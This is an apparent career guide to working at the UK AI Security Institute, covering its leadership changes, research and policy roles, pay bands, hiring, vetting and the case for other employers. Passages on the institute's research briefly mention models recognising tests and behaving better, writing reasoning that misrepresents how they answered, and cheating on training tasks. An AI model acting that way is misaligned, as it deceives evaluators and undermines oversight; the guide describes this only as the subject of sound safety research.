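# Working at the UK AI Security Institute as a safety or policy career

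## The institute and its technical and policy jobs

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK government. Its staff test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before release, and advise ministers on the results. In June 2026 it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its *Director AISI* advert. Its *About* page put its funding at £66 million a year. AISI is not a regulator. It has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

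Most people who take a job at AISI become civil servants. Pay bands, competition rules, nationality rules and vetting come from the wider civil service. AISI has obtained exceptions to several of these for its technical staff, but hardly any for its policy staff.

### Origin, place in government and leaders

AISI began as a small government unit called the Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June 2023 the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and entrepreneur, to chair it. The unit became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the AI summit at Bletchley Park. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced its present name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the change was meant to reflect a focus on AI risks with security implications.

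For most of its existence, AISI was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Andy Burnham abolished in his first week as prime minister in July 2026. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) gives responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of government. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) places AISI under a new unit at Number 10, the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. The two accounts probably describe the same move, since the new office takes in the core Cabinet Office functions that serve the prime minister. AISI's website still carried DSIT's name at the end of November 2026. Job adverts from before the summer also name DSIT as the employer, so anyone applying from one should ask which department now issues the contract.

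The institute's leadership has turned over almost completely in little more than a year. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott in autumn 2025, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* first reported. Beaumont has since returned to GCHQ. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) named Henry de Zoete as the new director in August and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer. De Zoete advised the prime minister on AI until July 2024 and led the work to set up the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Burnikell is a career civil servant. His government biography, *Nate Burnikell*, lists an internship for undergraduates from poorer backgrounds, the Fast Stream (the civil service's graduate scheme), and roles as head of safety in the 2023 taskforce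 and later deputy director of AISI's research unit. By 30 November, AISI was introducing both men as directors, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

Jade Leung, who was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, gave up those full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She moved to a lighter role as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Hogarth was still chair in June 2026, and the September announcement did not mention a successor.

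AISI's scientific leadership is less settled. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page of late November lists Geoffrey Irving, long the chief scientist, as "Former Chief Scientist", and it is unclear who, if anyone, has replaced him. It is also unclear who, if anyone, has become chief research officer, a post AISI advertised in June. In October AISI was inviting expressions of interest from would-be research directors. A researcher who applies at the end of 2026 may well accept an offer without knowing who will set the scientific agenda, and would do well to ask at interview.

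### What technical staff do

AISI's technical staff are mostly research scientists and research engineers. Its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert, which closed in June 2026, gives the clearest account of how the two roles differ. The advert was for the Model Transparency team, which studies whether tests of AI models can still be trusted. A model may recognise a test and behave better during it, or write out reasoning that does not match how it reached its answer. Either would undermine the safety claims that governments and companies base on testing.

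Scientists on the team keep up with the literature, propose and design experiments, analyse the results and write the papers. Engineers build the software that lets those experiments run quickly and at scale. One sample project is a benchmark for "chain-of-thought monitorability", which would measure how well an overseer could catch bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. AISI is in a good position to build this benchmark because several companies let it see their models' reasoning. A scientist would decide what counts as a fair measure, and an engineer would write the software to run thousands of trials across models from different firms. AISI says it is happy to hire people who fall between the two roles.

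Other projects in the advert involve reproducing a known failure in models whose weights anyone can download. In one such failure, a model learns to cheat on its training tasks and then misbehaves in unrelated ways. Staff may also look for signs of misalignment in a model's internal activity when its behaviour shows none. Some of the work is closer to auditing than to research. Staff read a developer's risk assessment or safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release) and give an independent view before the developer decides.

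The entry requirements are practical. Scientists need hands-on research experience with large language models, the ability to code experiments, and a knack for finding flaws in safety claims. Engineers must be able to write production-quality Python and have experience running language models at scale. Blog posts count as evidence of good work alongside publications. Both scientists and engineers need to be able to build and supervise AI agents and check the quality of their output.

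The work varies by team. The AI Security Institute advertised in April 2026 for a cyber security researcher to design metrics for tests of hacking ability, help bring new "cyber ranges" (simulated networks for a model to attack) into use, and write up the findings for technical and lay readers. Four of the eight entries on the October list of openings were actual vacancies: a software engineer for chemical and biological risks, an engineering lead on human influence, the leader of a workstream on risks from AI agents, and a researcher to attack models in search of misalignment. The other four were standing invitations to express interest.

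### What policy staff do

The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* advert of March 2026, which offered a salary of £54,415 to £64,995, describes a different kind of work. AISI wanted "a seasoned Whitehall operator", meaning someone who knows how central government departments work and how to get decisions out of them. The person hired would work in a strategy team of nine, lead AI security advice to ministers, prepare them for business in Parliament, and build alliances with officials elsewhere in government.

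The most distinctive duty is removing legal and policy obstacles to the research. AISI's two recent examples were reforms to the Computer Misuse Act, the main British law against hacking, and reforms to testing for explicit material. Both concern rules that can hinder the institute's own experiments. A good official in this post may do as much for the research as another researcher would, but won't be named on the paper. The job is also partly political, because the strategy team exists partly to secure the ministerial support that AISI needs to keep operating.

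The person specification required experience of advising ministers or senior officials directly and a deep understanding of Whitehall, which ruled out most people who knew AI policy only from a think tank or a university.

More junior posts are easier to enter. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) advertised for a *Transformative AI Engagement Officer* in February 2026, at £40,415 to £48,620, it listed government experience as only desirable. It asked instead for a deep understanding of how AI systems work and how they could threaten national security. The officer would turn research into slides and demonstrations for other departments and prepare AISI's leaders for meetings with ministers. In July 2026, AISI advertised for a *Strategy & Delivery Adviser* at £44,620 to £52,090, based in London or Manchester. The adviser would join the team that studies how AI systems influence what people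 believe and do.

### Pay

AISI hires technical staff at five levels, numbered 3 to 7. Their pay consists of a base salary and a technical allowance. Staff receive the allowance in their monthly pay and can spend it as they like, so for ordinary purposes the total is their salary. The figures below come from AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026. The last column shows the employer's pension contribution, which is 28.97% of the base salary.

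| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,540 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,720 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,850 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,610 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,610 |

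The split between base salary and allowance matters for the pension because the employer contributes 28.97% of the base alone. Someone who joins at Level 5 on £105,000 receives £61,620 in base and £43,380 in allowance, so the employer contributes about £17,850 a year. Applying the same percentage to the whole salary would give about £30,400, an overestimate of more than £12,500. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base, so promotion from one to the other raises the salary by at least £10,000 but doesn't change the employer's contribution.

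Total pay was the same in the June and September adverts, but the split between base salary and allowance changed. At Level 5, the base rose from £58,040 to £61,620 and the allowance fell by the same amount. New recruits at that level gained about £1,000 a year in pension contributions.

AISI expected to fill its advertised Model Transparency post at Level 4, or at Level 5 for an exceptional candidate. Most applicants for similar posts can therefore more realistically expect £85,000 to £95,000 than the £145,000 at the top of the range.

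Policy staff receive no technical allowance, so a strategy lead on £54,415 earns at least £30,000 less in total salary than a Level 4 researcher, despite having a higher base salary and a larger employer pension contribution (£15,764). New entrants can expect to start at the bottom of the policy pay band.

The pay gap between technical and policy jobs is widest at the top. In June 2026 AISI advertised for two "equal co-leaders", a chief research officer on £230,000 to £240,000 and a director on £100,000 to £162,500. The lowest salary offered for the chief research officer was £67,500 more than the highest offered for the director. The chief research officer would lead on scientific direction and technical capability, and the director on policy, national security and operations. They would share responsibility for the institute's strategy and reputation.

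The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert set an expected stay of one year, compared with three for the director, though neither is contractually binding. It also asked for a significant body of original research in frontier AI, whereas the director needed only the ability to learn the technical side quickly. The chief research officer's pension contribution, unlike an ordinary researcher's, is based on the full salary. On £230,000, it comes to £66,631 a year, which is more than the starting pay of a Level 3 researcher. The government evidently thought it had to compete harder to hire a scientist than an administrator.

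### How AISI chooses people

Technical applicants send a CV and a short written statement. Those who pass the first review have a screening call, then a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. The assessment may be a technical interview or a take-home coding test. The red-team advert lists the research interview before the technical assessment, and AISI warns that candidates may face only some of the stages.

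The hiring process for the strategy lead had fewer stages but required more writing. Applicants wrote a personal statement of up to 750 words covering their experience of Whitehall, an example of handling sensitive or urgent business, and why they wanted the job. If too many people applied, AISI would sift them on their CVs alone. A 20-minute screening interview followed.

Before the main interview, candidates received a short scenario and wrote a ministerial briefing of no more than two pages on a topical AI issue. AISI encouraged them to use AI, then asked at interview which model and prompts they had used. The interviewers wanted to know why candidates had framed the issue as they did, and whether a minister with no technical background could act on the briefing. The interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and also tested three standard civil service "behaviours": seeing the big picture, making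 effective decisions, and communicating and influencing. The last stage was an informal "fireside chat" with AISI's leaders.

AISI says on its careers page that non-technical applicants need not answer in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result), but in its advert for a strategy lead it told applicants to prepare examples in that format. Applicants lose little by preparing STAR examples.

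### Appointment by exception

The civil service normally has to appoint on merit after a fair and open competition, and AISI recruited its strategy lead this way. However, under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, can exempt an appointment from the competition rule when the needs of the service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten categories, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills. Departments can usually make temporary appointments of this kind themselves, subject to audit, but they need the Commission's prior approval for the most senior or highest-paid ones. The Commission publishes those cases every month.

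AISI approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the two bodies then piloted "class approvals". The Commission approved a class of appointments in advance, and AISI could recruit a small number of people within it if it met set conditions on the type of role and the method of selection, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reported back regularly, the Commission let it recruit more people, and other organisations have since adopted the method.

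Both parties to the arrangement call it a success, though both have an interest in saying so. The Commission gives no figures for how many people AISI hired this way or how long each appointment took, so an applicant can't count on a decision within a week.

These exceptions normally last for a fixed period. One of the ten categories allows a department to make a suitable appointee permanent later, as a separate step. Neither research advert gives a contract length, so anyone about to leave a permanent job for AISI should find out which route the offer uses, when the contract ends, and what would have to happen for the job to continue.

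### Nationality, visas and clearance

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Policy applicants must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, which admit British and Irish nationals, Commonwealth nationals who already have the right to work in the UK, and many Europeans with settled or pre-settled status. AISI did not offer visa sponsorship for the strategy lead and engagement officer posts.

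Applicants from outside the UK should check each advert, because eligibility rules vary by role. The careers page lists indefinite leave to remain as sufficient for non-technical roles, but for the strategy lead job AISI accepted it only from people who had been eligible for the EU Settlement Scheme by the end of 2020. An American with permanent residence might therefore think they were eligible from the careers page, then learn from the advert that they were not. In the June leadership adverts, AISI offered foreign candidates for chief research officer an alternative appointment route but did not offer one to candidates for director.

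Civil service rules also let departments reserve certain sensitive posts for UK nationals. AISI did not reserve the red-team, Model Transparency, strategy lead, engagement officer or leadership posts. But it sets terms for each post separately, and posts closer to the intelligence agencies could well be reserved.

Recruits also need security clearance, which can be harder to get than a visa for those from abroad. Every successful candidate undergoes a criminal record check and the baseline personnel check. For the two research posts, AISI also strongly preferred people eligible for the counter-terrorist check (CTC). The strategy lead, the engagement officer and the director needed the more thorough security check (SC). CTC and SC usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and developed vetting (DV), the highest of the three levels, usually requires ten or more. A researcher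 who has never lived in the UK can therefore get a visa for a technical post but still be at a disadvantage against an equally good candidate who has lived there for a few years.

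## The case for joining: Ian Hogarth, Geoffrey Irving and 80,000 Hours

The best-known arguments for working at AISI come from Ian Hogarth, who recruited its first team; Geoffrey Irving, who left Google DeepMind to become one of its research directors; and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. None of them is an independent judge, because Hogarth hired Irving, both men wrote partly to recruit, and a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast used to test models at AISI.

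### Hogarth: a government that can check for itself

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused a PhD to join. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), published that September, Hogarth argued that the government needed more such researchers. He wrote that AI systems good at writing software or modelling biology might also make cyber attacks and biological threats worse. He argued that a neutral third party had to measure those abilities, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

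Hogarth also disputed a claim by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, that nobody in government could get AI right. Hogarth said this "cannot be true" if society is to cope with the pace of progress. That explains why government needs to get AI right, but it isn't evidence that it can. As evidence, Hogarth offered his record of recruitment.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience in frontier AI |
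|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years |
| September 2023 | not given | over 50 years |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 years |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given |

The October figure comes from Hogarth's *Second progress report* (2023) and the February figures from his *Third progress report* (2024). In September Hogarth had written cautiously that state capacity had grown tenfold in 11 weeks "if this is our metric". By February he was calling years of experience the institute's "core KPI", or main measure of performance. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gave only the number of researchers.

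Years of experience do measure whether people who had worked on the most advanced models would come to work for the government, which was in real doubt. Hogarth's second report called persuading them the hardest part of the job. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*. In July 2023, a potential recruit told Hogarth that he might never get "someone like Geoffrey Irving", and seven months later Hogarth announced that he had recruited Irving.

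The figure is a much weaker measure of what the team could do. Twenty people with two years' experience each score the same as four people with ten. A year spent making models more capable counts as much as a year spent testing them for biological risks. Hogarth didn't explain how he counted part-timers such as Yarin Gal, a research director who kept his post at Oxford. The total also doesn't show how long people stay. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic, left after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director in October, had stepped back by February.

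Hogarth's argument also has a gap, because a neutral third party need not be part of the state. In his first report, he announced a partnership with ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Government could add knowledge of national security and direct access to ministers. The director of GCHQ sat on the taskforce's advisory board, and Hogarth reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. His argument is therefore most persuasive for work that draws on secret information or informs ministers' decisions. It is weaker for general research on AI models, which a non-profit could do just as independently.

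The case for joining is also somewhat weaker for new recruits now. In the summer of 2023, a single researcher made up a large share of the government's expertise. Someone who joins now will be one of more than 100 technical staff, and needs a more specific reason to think the institute is short of their skills.

### Irving: time, coordination and safety cases

Irving had worked in machine learning for ten years and had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He is best known for "debate", a proposed way of training AI in which two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, in the hope that the honest side wins. In October 2024 he explained his move in *Why I joined AISI*, an essay for AISI's website.

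The essay starts with the slow progress of safety research. Irving thought many methods could work in principle, but all of them still had to pass conceptual or experimental milestones before anyone could rely on them. Researchers had known about many of the problems for years, but the field lacked the time to solve them. In his view, most people at AI companies mean well, but the market pushes them to put speed before caution, and governments can help them coordinate on something safer. He therefore sees great value in bringing risks and uncertainties into the open, where governments can act on them.

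Irving thought he in particular should do this work because too few people were doing it, especially senior researchers. All safety work is short of people, he wrote, but technical work close to policy is even shorter. He thought that, as things stood, a few more people should follow him, but not everyone.

His last reason was more personal. Safety work inside a company makes its models safer and also speeds up AI as a whole. Irving believed the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases, but he found the trade-off uncomfortable to live with every day. At AISI he could do work he was confident was good overall.

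The claim about scarcity is plausible, but Irving gave no figures for it. He said only that he had discussed the decision with a lot of people and all but one had favoured AISI. He didn't say who they were or how many he asked. They were also judging an unusual offer, a research directorship for one of the most experienced people in the field, and might have answered a recent graduate differently. The essay is also a recruitment notice, in which Irving praised his colleagues and the lunchtime conversation and invited scientists and engineers to apply. Still, he had given up a senior post at DeepMind, which is better evidence of his sincerity than anything in the essay.

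The contrast with company work is less sharp than he made it sound. AISI says its Model Transparency team shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind and works directly with their safety teams. Helping a company solve a safety problem might also help it release its next model sooner. AISI's staff have no product to sell and are one step further from that effect than a company's own researchers, but their work may still contribute to it.

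When Irving joined in April 2024, most of AISI's technical work tested whether models could do dangerous things and how well their safeguards held. While deciding whether to join, he had asked what would be left for him to do. Someone replied "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics. He then spent most of his time on safety cases for loss of control, the risk that an AI system slips out of human control and causes severe harm.

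A minister needs more than a test result to judge whether a model is safe. A safety case sets out the claim, the evidence, and the reasoning that connects them, so that critics can look for weaknesses. The reasoning has to change as models improve. If a model is too weak to do serious damage, tests that demonstrate this may be enough. Once a model is strong enough, its developer has to argue that safeguards would stop it or that it would not try. Irving set out to map these arguments across levels of ability and safety methods. Such a map also shows which arguments nobody can yet make, and he wanted governments to see that kind of uncertainty.

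### What Irving has said since

Irving announced in May 2026 that he was leaving AISI for family reasons and would return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit. In *Reflections on AISI* he called it his favourite job so far and wrote that his reasons for joining still held.

AISI split the Safety Case Team into several teams because different risks need different kinds of oversight. Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have put defences in place that AISI can concentrate on breaking. Loss of control is more disputed. When AISI began studying how to contain an untrustworthy model, no developer was using any such measures, so one group of researchers had to invent defences for another group to attack. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. Irving's own job also changed, from spending about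 80% of his time on specialist research to spending about 80% advising most of the institute's research teams, which matters for a senior scientist who wants to spend the week on one problem.

He had seen the move as giving up safety research to advise on policy, because he assumed that the research he cared about needed a company's models and scale. He later wrote, "This was a bad take!" Some work goes most smoothly inside a company, but company safety teams cover a fairly narrow range of strategies, and outsiders can try the rest. So AISI's work is sometimes valuable because AISI is part of government, and sometimes because it is a good independent research group.

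The second reason is also an argument for other employers. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from AISI's alignment team had joined the new non-profit, then called Sequent, which has since become Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it has $108 million from that philanthropic funder and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution now offers researchers the independence to work on alignment, meaning how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but a researcher who also wants to advise ministers still has a reason to prefer AISI.

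Irving's first premise has since become more urgent. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him in August 2026 and asked when AI development should slow down, he answered "Now", and added that a careful analysis would probably have put the right moment some time ago. He guessed that fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it. If so, coordination matters even more than he argued in 2024, but a job at AISI helps with it only if the institute's findings reach those people or someone they listen to. Irving reports plenty of access to senior decision makers. In his first days he checked the technical wording of the safety commitments that companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. He says much of the other influence happened behind the scenes, where outsiders can't check it.

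### 80,000 Hours: scarce skills and the counterfactual

80,000 Hours recommends AISI but says little about it. Its 2026 career review, *AI security*, lists the institute among the most established employers in that field, alongside the leading AI companies and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The review also gives AISI as its example of a government body working on the control of misaligned AI. The job-board entry, *UK Government, AI Security Institute*, had six open roles in June 2026 and a short, neutral description. 80,000 Hours does not argue in either place that AISI is better than the other employers on the list.

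The argument has to come from what 80,000 Hours writes about government work in general, most of it with the United States in mind. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* makes the main claim, that policy badly lacks people with quantitative training, and illustrates it with the American limits on chip exports to China. The 2022 rules restricted chips above a certain level of performance, and within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip of the same underlying design with one specification changed just enough to fall below the limit. Officials had agreed on the goal, but the rules lost much of their effect because of a technical definition. AISI's staff deal with a similar problem whenever they tell a minister what a model's test results do and don't establish.

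80,000 Hours' *The case for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy* (2024) adds that technical people underrate what they could do in policy, and that even a bachelor's degree in computer science can be highly sought after. That advice came from people working in Washington. It would mislead applicants for AISI's research posts, which require hands-on experience with large language models, but it fits the junior policy posts much better.

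In October 2026, the 80,000 Hours job board was still sending readers to the organisation's *Policy-oriented government jobs*, a review of the UK civil service that predates AISI. For work on AI risk, the review suggests the Government Office for Science and the ministry then responsible for digital policy. Its list of places to work is out of date, but its reasoning is still useful.

The review's first argument for working in government is that officials can improve how public money is spent. An £802 billion budget divided among 419,400 civil servants is about £2 million each a year. If a talented official improves how well that money is spent by 1% to 10%, which 80,000 Hours offers only as a rough impression, the benefit might reach hundreds of thousands of pounds. The same calculation makes a much weaker case for AISI. Its £66 million budget divided among 200 staff is £330,000 each, and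 1% to 10% of that is £3,300 to £33,000, which is less than the salary for any of its advertised jobs. The value of working at AISI therefore has to come from changing what companies and ministers do.

The review's next question is whether the reader would do the job better than the person who would otherwise get it (the counterfactual test). If AISI's second choice is nearly as good, an applicant who takes the post adds only the small difference between them, and gives up the work they would have done elsewhere. If Irving is right that few experienced researchers work near policy, the test favours them, because without them a post might stay empty or go to someone much weaker. Policy generalists will find it harder to pass, since Whitehall already has many capable ones. They need what 80,000 Hours calls an "edge", such as specialist knowledge or unusual attention to the long-term effects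 of policy.

One piece of the old advice seems to weigh against joining AISI. The review steers graduates away from analytical specialisms such as statistics, because generalists usually decide the main parts of a policy and specialists only supply the analysis. AISI tries to change this by making technical findings its main product and hiring policy staff to take them to ministers. Irving describes meetings where machine learning researchers, lawyers and officials worked out the government's approach together, which suggests that this has worked at least some of the time. However, he was the chief scientist, and junior researchers may see less of this collaboration.

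A talented recruit can also do harm. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns that officials may give the impression that someone is managing the risks of AI when nobody is. This danger is especially high at an institute that tests models, because the public may assume that a model is safe just because it has been tested.

### Whom it suits and what it builds

Among technical staff, the case for joining is strongest for research leaders. Irving aimed his farewell appeal at them, since he was in effect looking for his own successor. He also thought there were few better places to start a career, because junior staff can do advanced safety research for a public purpose under excellent mentors. Irving has now left and several senior posts are unsettled, so junior applicants have good reason to ask who would mentor them.

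Security specialists also have a good case for joining. 80,000 Hours argues that an experienced security professional can learn the necessary AI far more easily than an AI specialist can learn security. Someone who has spent years breaking into networks may therefore be a stronger candidate for AISI's cyber work than they think.

The policy jobs suit people who write quickly and clearly, learn new subjects fast and can explain technical results to people with no technical training. They also have to be willing to carry out decisions they disagree with. 80,000 Hours advises anyone who hates organisational politics to look elsewhere, and a strategy team has to deal with those politics because its job includes keeping ministers supportive.

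Researchers at AISI can build a publication record and get to know the safety teams at the main AI companies and officials in Britain and allied governments. Policy staff learn how to brief ministers and how decisions get through Whitehall. 80,000 Hours cautions that private employers often undervalue civil service experience. That should concern AISI's policy staff more than its engineers, who use much the same skills as engineers in industry.

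Some former staff have done well. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, worked mostly on pre-deployment testing at AISI, then moved to GovAI, an AI policy think tank, before becoming a podcast host. Members of the alignment team went on to Resolution. But these are the careers that get noticed, so they are a poor guide to what the average leaver can expect.

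## The case for working elsewhere

AISI's founding team, led by Hogarth, acknowledged in a 2023 progress report quoted by Computer Weekly that pay for machine learning researchers had "ballooned", and that the prestige of the leading AI organisations and the chance to learn there also drew people away from government. Other arguments for working elsewhere concern what AISI staff may say in public, which risks they may study and where they can go next.

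### Pay

AISI still paid less than the private sector in November 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. They don't say how much less, so an applicant has to compare a current company offer with AISI's pay scale. AISI's leadership advert gives some idea of the gap. The minimum salary for a chief research officer was £85,000 above the top of the ordinary technical scale, presumably to match what good candidates could earn elsewhere. A company may also offer shares, which the civil service can't match.

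The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's publicly funded national institute for data science and AI, runs a defence and security programme in London and hires people with some of the skills that the AI Security Institute looks for.

| Employer and post | Advert closed | Salary | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical Level 3 | September 2026 | £65,000–£75,000 | not stated |
| AISI, technical Level 4 | September 2026 | £85,000–£95,000 | not stated |
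| Alan Turing Institute, cyber-resilience research | September 2026 | £45,505–£51,241 | fixed term |
| Alan Turing Institute, defence and security | July 2026 | £54,612–£58,482 | fixed term |
| Alan Turing Institute, data science for defence | July 2026 | £54,612–£65,890 | permanent |

On salary alone, AISI is a better choice than Turing. A Level 4 researcher at AISI starts on £19,110 more than the maximum salary for the best-paid Turing post. The jobs differ, though, since the Turing data scientists work on radio signals and AISI's researchers work on frontier models, where companies compete harder for staff.

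Some non-profits may pay well too. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution, his new alignment non-profit, can offer its researchers good pay, though he gave no figure.

AISI has no pay advantage over the Turing for policy staff. The strategy lead's range of £54,415 to £64,995 is almost the same as the Turing's for a permanent data scientist. Another department would probably pay about as much at the same grade, so promotion is a better reason than money to move within Whitehall.

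Think tanks and company policy teams are harder to compare with AISI because of its pension. On a salary of £54,415, AISI contributes another £15,764 to the pension, for a total of £70,179. A think tank that contributed 8% would have to offer a salary of about £65,000 to spend as much on the same person. These figures show what the employer spends, not what the employee gets, because the main civil service scheme bases pensions on salary and length of service.

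### AI companies

Pay aside, the best reason to join an AI company is that its researchers can change the model. AISI's staff can find a fault and recommend a fix, but the developer decides whether to act. A company researcher may be able to change the training that produced the fault. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving says companies are the best place for research that needs, for example, reinforcement learning (training by reward) at full scale or a complete view of the internals of the most advanced models.

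Irving and his co-founders considered joining a company and decided against it. In a post announcing their plans, Resolution acknowledged that doing so would have solved its problems with model access and security. But the founders thought their research might find only obstacles to making advanced AI safe, and "it is easier to be loud from the outside". They also doubted that a company's promise of freedom would last, since urgent work on current models tends to pull people away from other approaches. The founders were recruiting when they wrote this, but they were also giving up model access and security that they plainly wanted.

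Some company researchers have reached a harsher view. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026), Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over concerns that the company and its competitors were not developing AI responsibly. Anthropic and OpenAI had already lost prominent staff over safety. These cases can't show how most safety researchers feel about their work, because contented employees don't make the news. But they show that a well-paid company job may come with a conflict of conscience that AISI's staff are less likely to face.

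### Non-profits and universities

Non-profit evaluators seem to offer much the same research as AISI without a minister to answer to or a product to sell, but there are fewer of them than there were. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of deception and loss of control, became a partner of Hogarth's taskforce in 2023. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated social purpose. It cited fast-growing demand for its work and set up a team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors AI agents. Apollo says new governance rules will protect its mission, but unlike AISI, it now has something to sell.

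Resolution remains a non-profit and competes most directly with AISI for alignment researchers. It wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, with its main office in Berkeley and some people working remotely from London. It is a good option for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists because no other large alignment organisation concentrates on theory. But Resolution does not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, and it admits that recruiting senior researchers may leave fewer opportunities for junior ones, so a recent graduate has a better chance at AISI.

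Resolution's founders also expect getting access to models to become harder. They think companies may refuse to share their most advanced models with outside groups that lack strong security, or may not be allowed to share them at all. AISI relies on companies' goodwill too, but a government body with vetted staff is easier to trust with an unreleased model than a new charity.

Universities leave researchers freer to choose their own questions and publish the answers, and an academic may not need to join AISI to work on its problems. AISI's alignment team hoped to turn gaps in current safety methods into well-defined problems for existing fields (AI Security Institute, *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, May 2025). It then put up money for the work through a fund that began with over £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown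 to £27 million and chosen its first 60 projects (AI Security Institute, 2026).

A grant may not bring the access to models that AISI's own staff have. Some academics, such as Yarin Gal, have combined a university post with work at AISI, and the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, still mentions secondments and consulting contracts. An academic who doesn't want to resign could ask about both.

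### Other parts of government

AISI advises on decisions that other departments make. An official who wants to write AI law or run policy on online fraud will usually be closer to those decisions in the department responsible. Such departments also offer a wider choice of next jobs than an institute of 200 people.

Technical specialists also have alternatives in the public sector. In a letter to Parliament's science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) named several of AISI's partners, including the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Someone who mainly wants to protect British networks might fit better at the centre, which is the national authority on cyber security. AISI's main attractions are its concentration of specialists in frontier models, which few other public bodies can offer, and a pay scale designed to attract them.

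### What staff may say, publish and do next

The Civil Service Code requires officials to serve the government of the day, whatever their own politics. They can argue against a policy in private, but they must carry it out once ministers have decided. They may not disclose official information without authority. An official who believes an instruction breaches the Code can complain, ultimately to the Civil Service Commission. An official who has used those procedures and still can't carry out the instruction has to resign.

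These rules matter more at AISI than in most government jobs. A researcher who concludes that a model is too dangerous to release can press the point internally, but can't publish the test results in protest if ministers decide to do nothing. Company employees have duties of confidentiality too, so this is mainly a reason for people who see warning the public as part of their job to choose a non-profit or a university. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he wants Resolution to publish obstacles as it finds them and celebrate them as much as its successes.

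Limits on publication vary by subject. AISI advertises opportunities to publish, and its alignment and transparency researchers do so. But AISI's *Our Research Agenda* warns that the institute can't reveal the full scope of its methods and aims, and it leaves out the details of work on dual-use science, research that could help both medicine and weapons. A biologist may therefore leave with much less to show a future employer than a colleague who studies alignment. Neither the careers page nor the Model Transparency advert explains who clears a paper or how long clearance takes. Applicants may want to ask what the team has published in the past year and what it had to hold back.

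Leaving for industry can also take time. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that the standard business appointment rules would apply to all its appointees when their terms ended. Under these rules, departing officials may need approval for an outside job, and the government can impose a waiting period or forbid them to lobby former colleagues. The rules are meant to stop officials from favouring a future employer or taking inside knowledge to it. Their strictness depends on the official's seniority and past dealings with the new employer. A tester who has handled unreleased models from several companies should expect questions about joining one of them.

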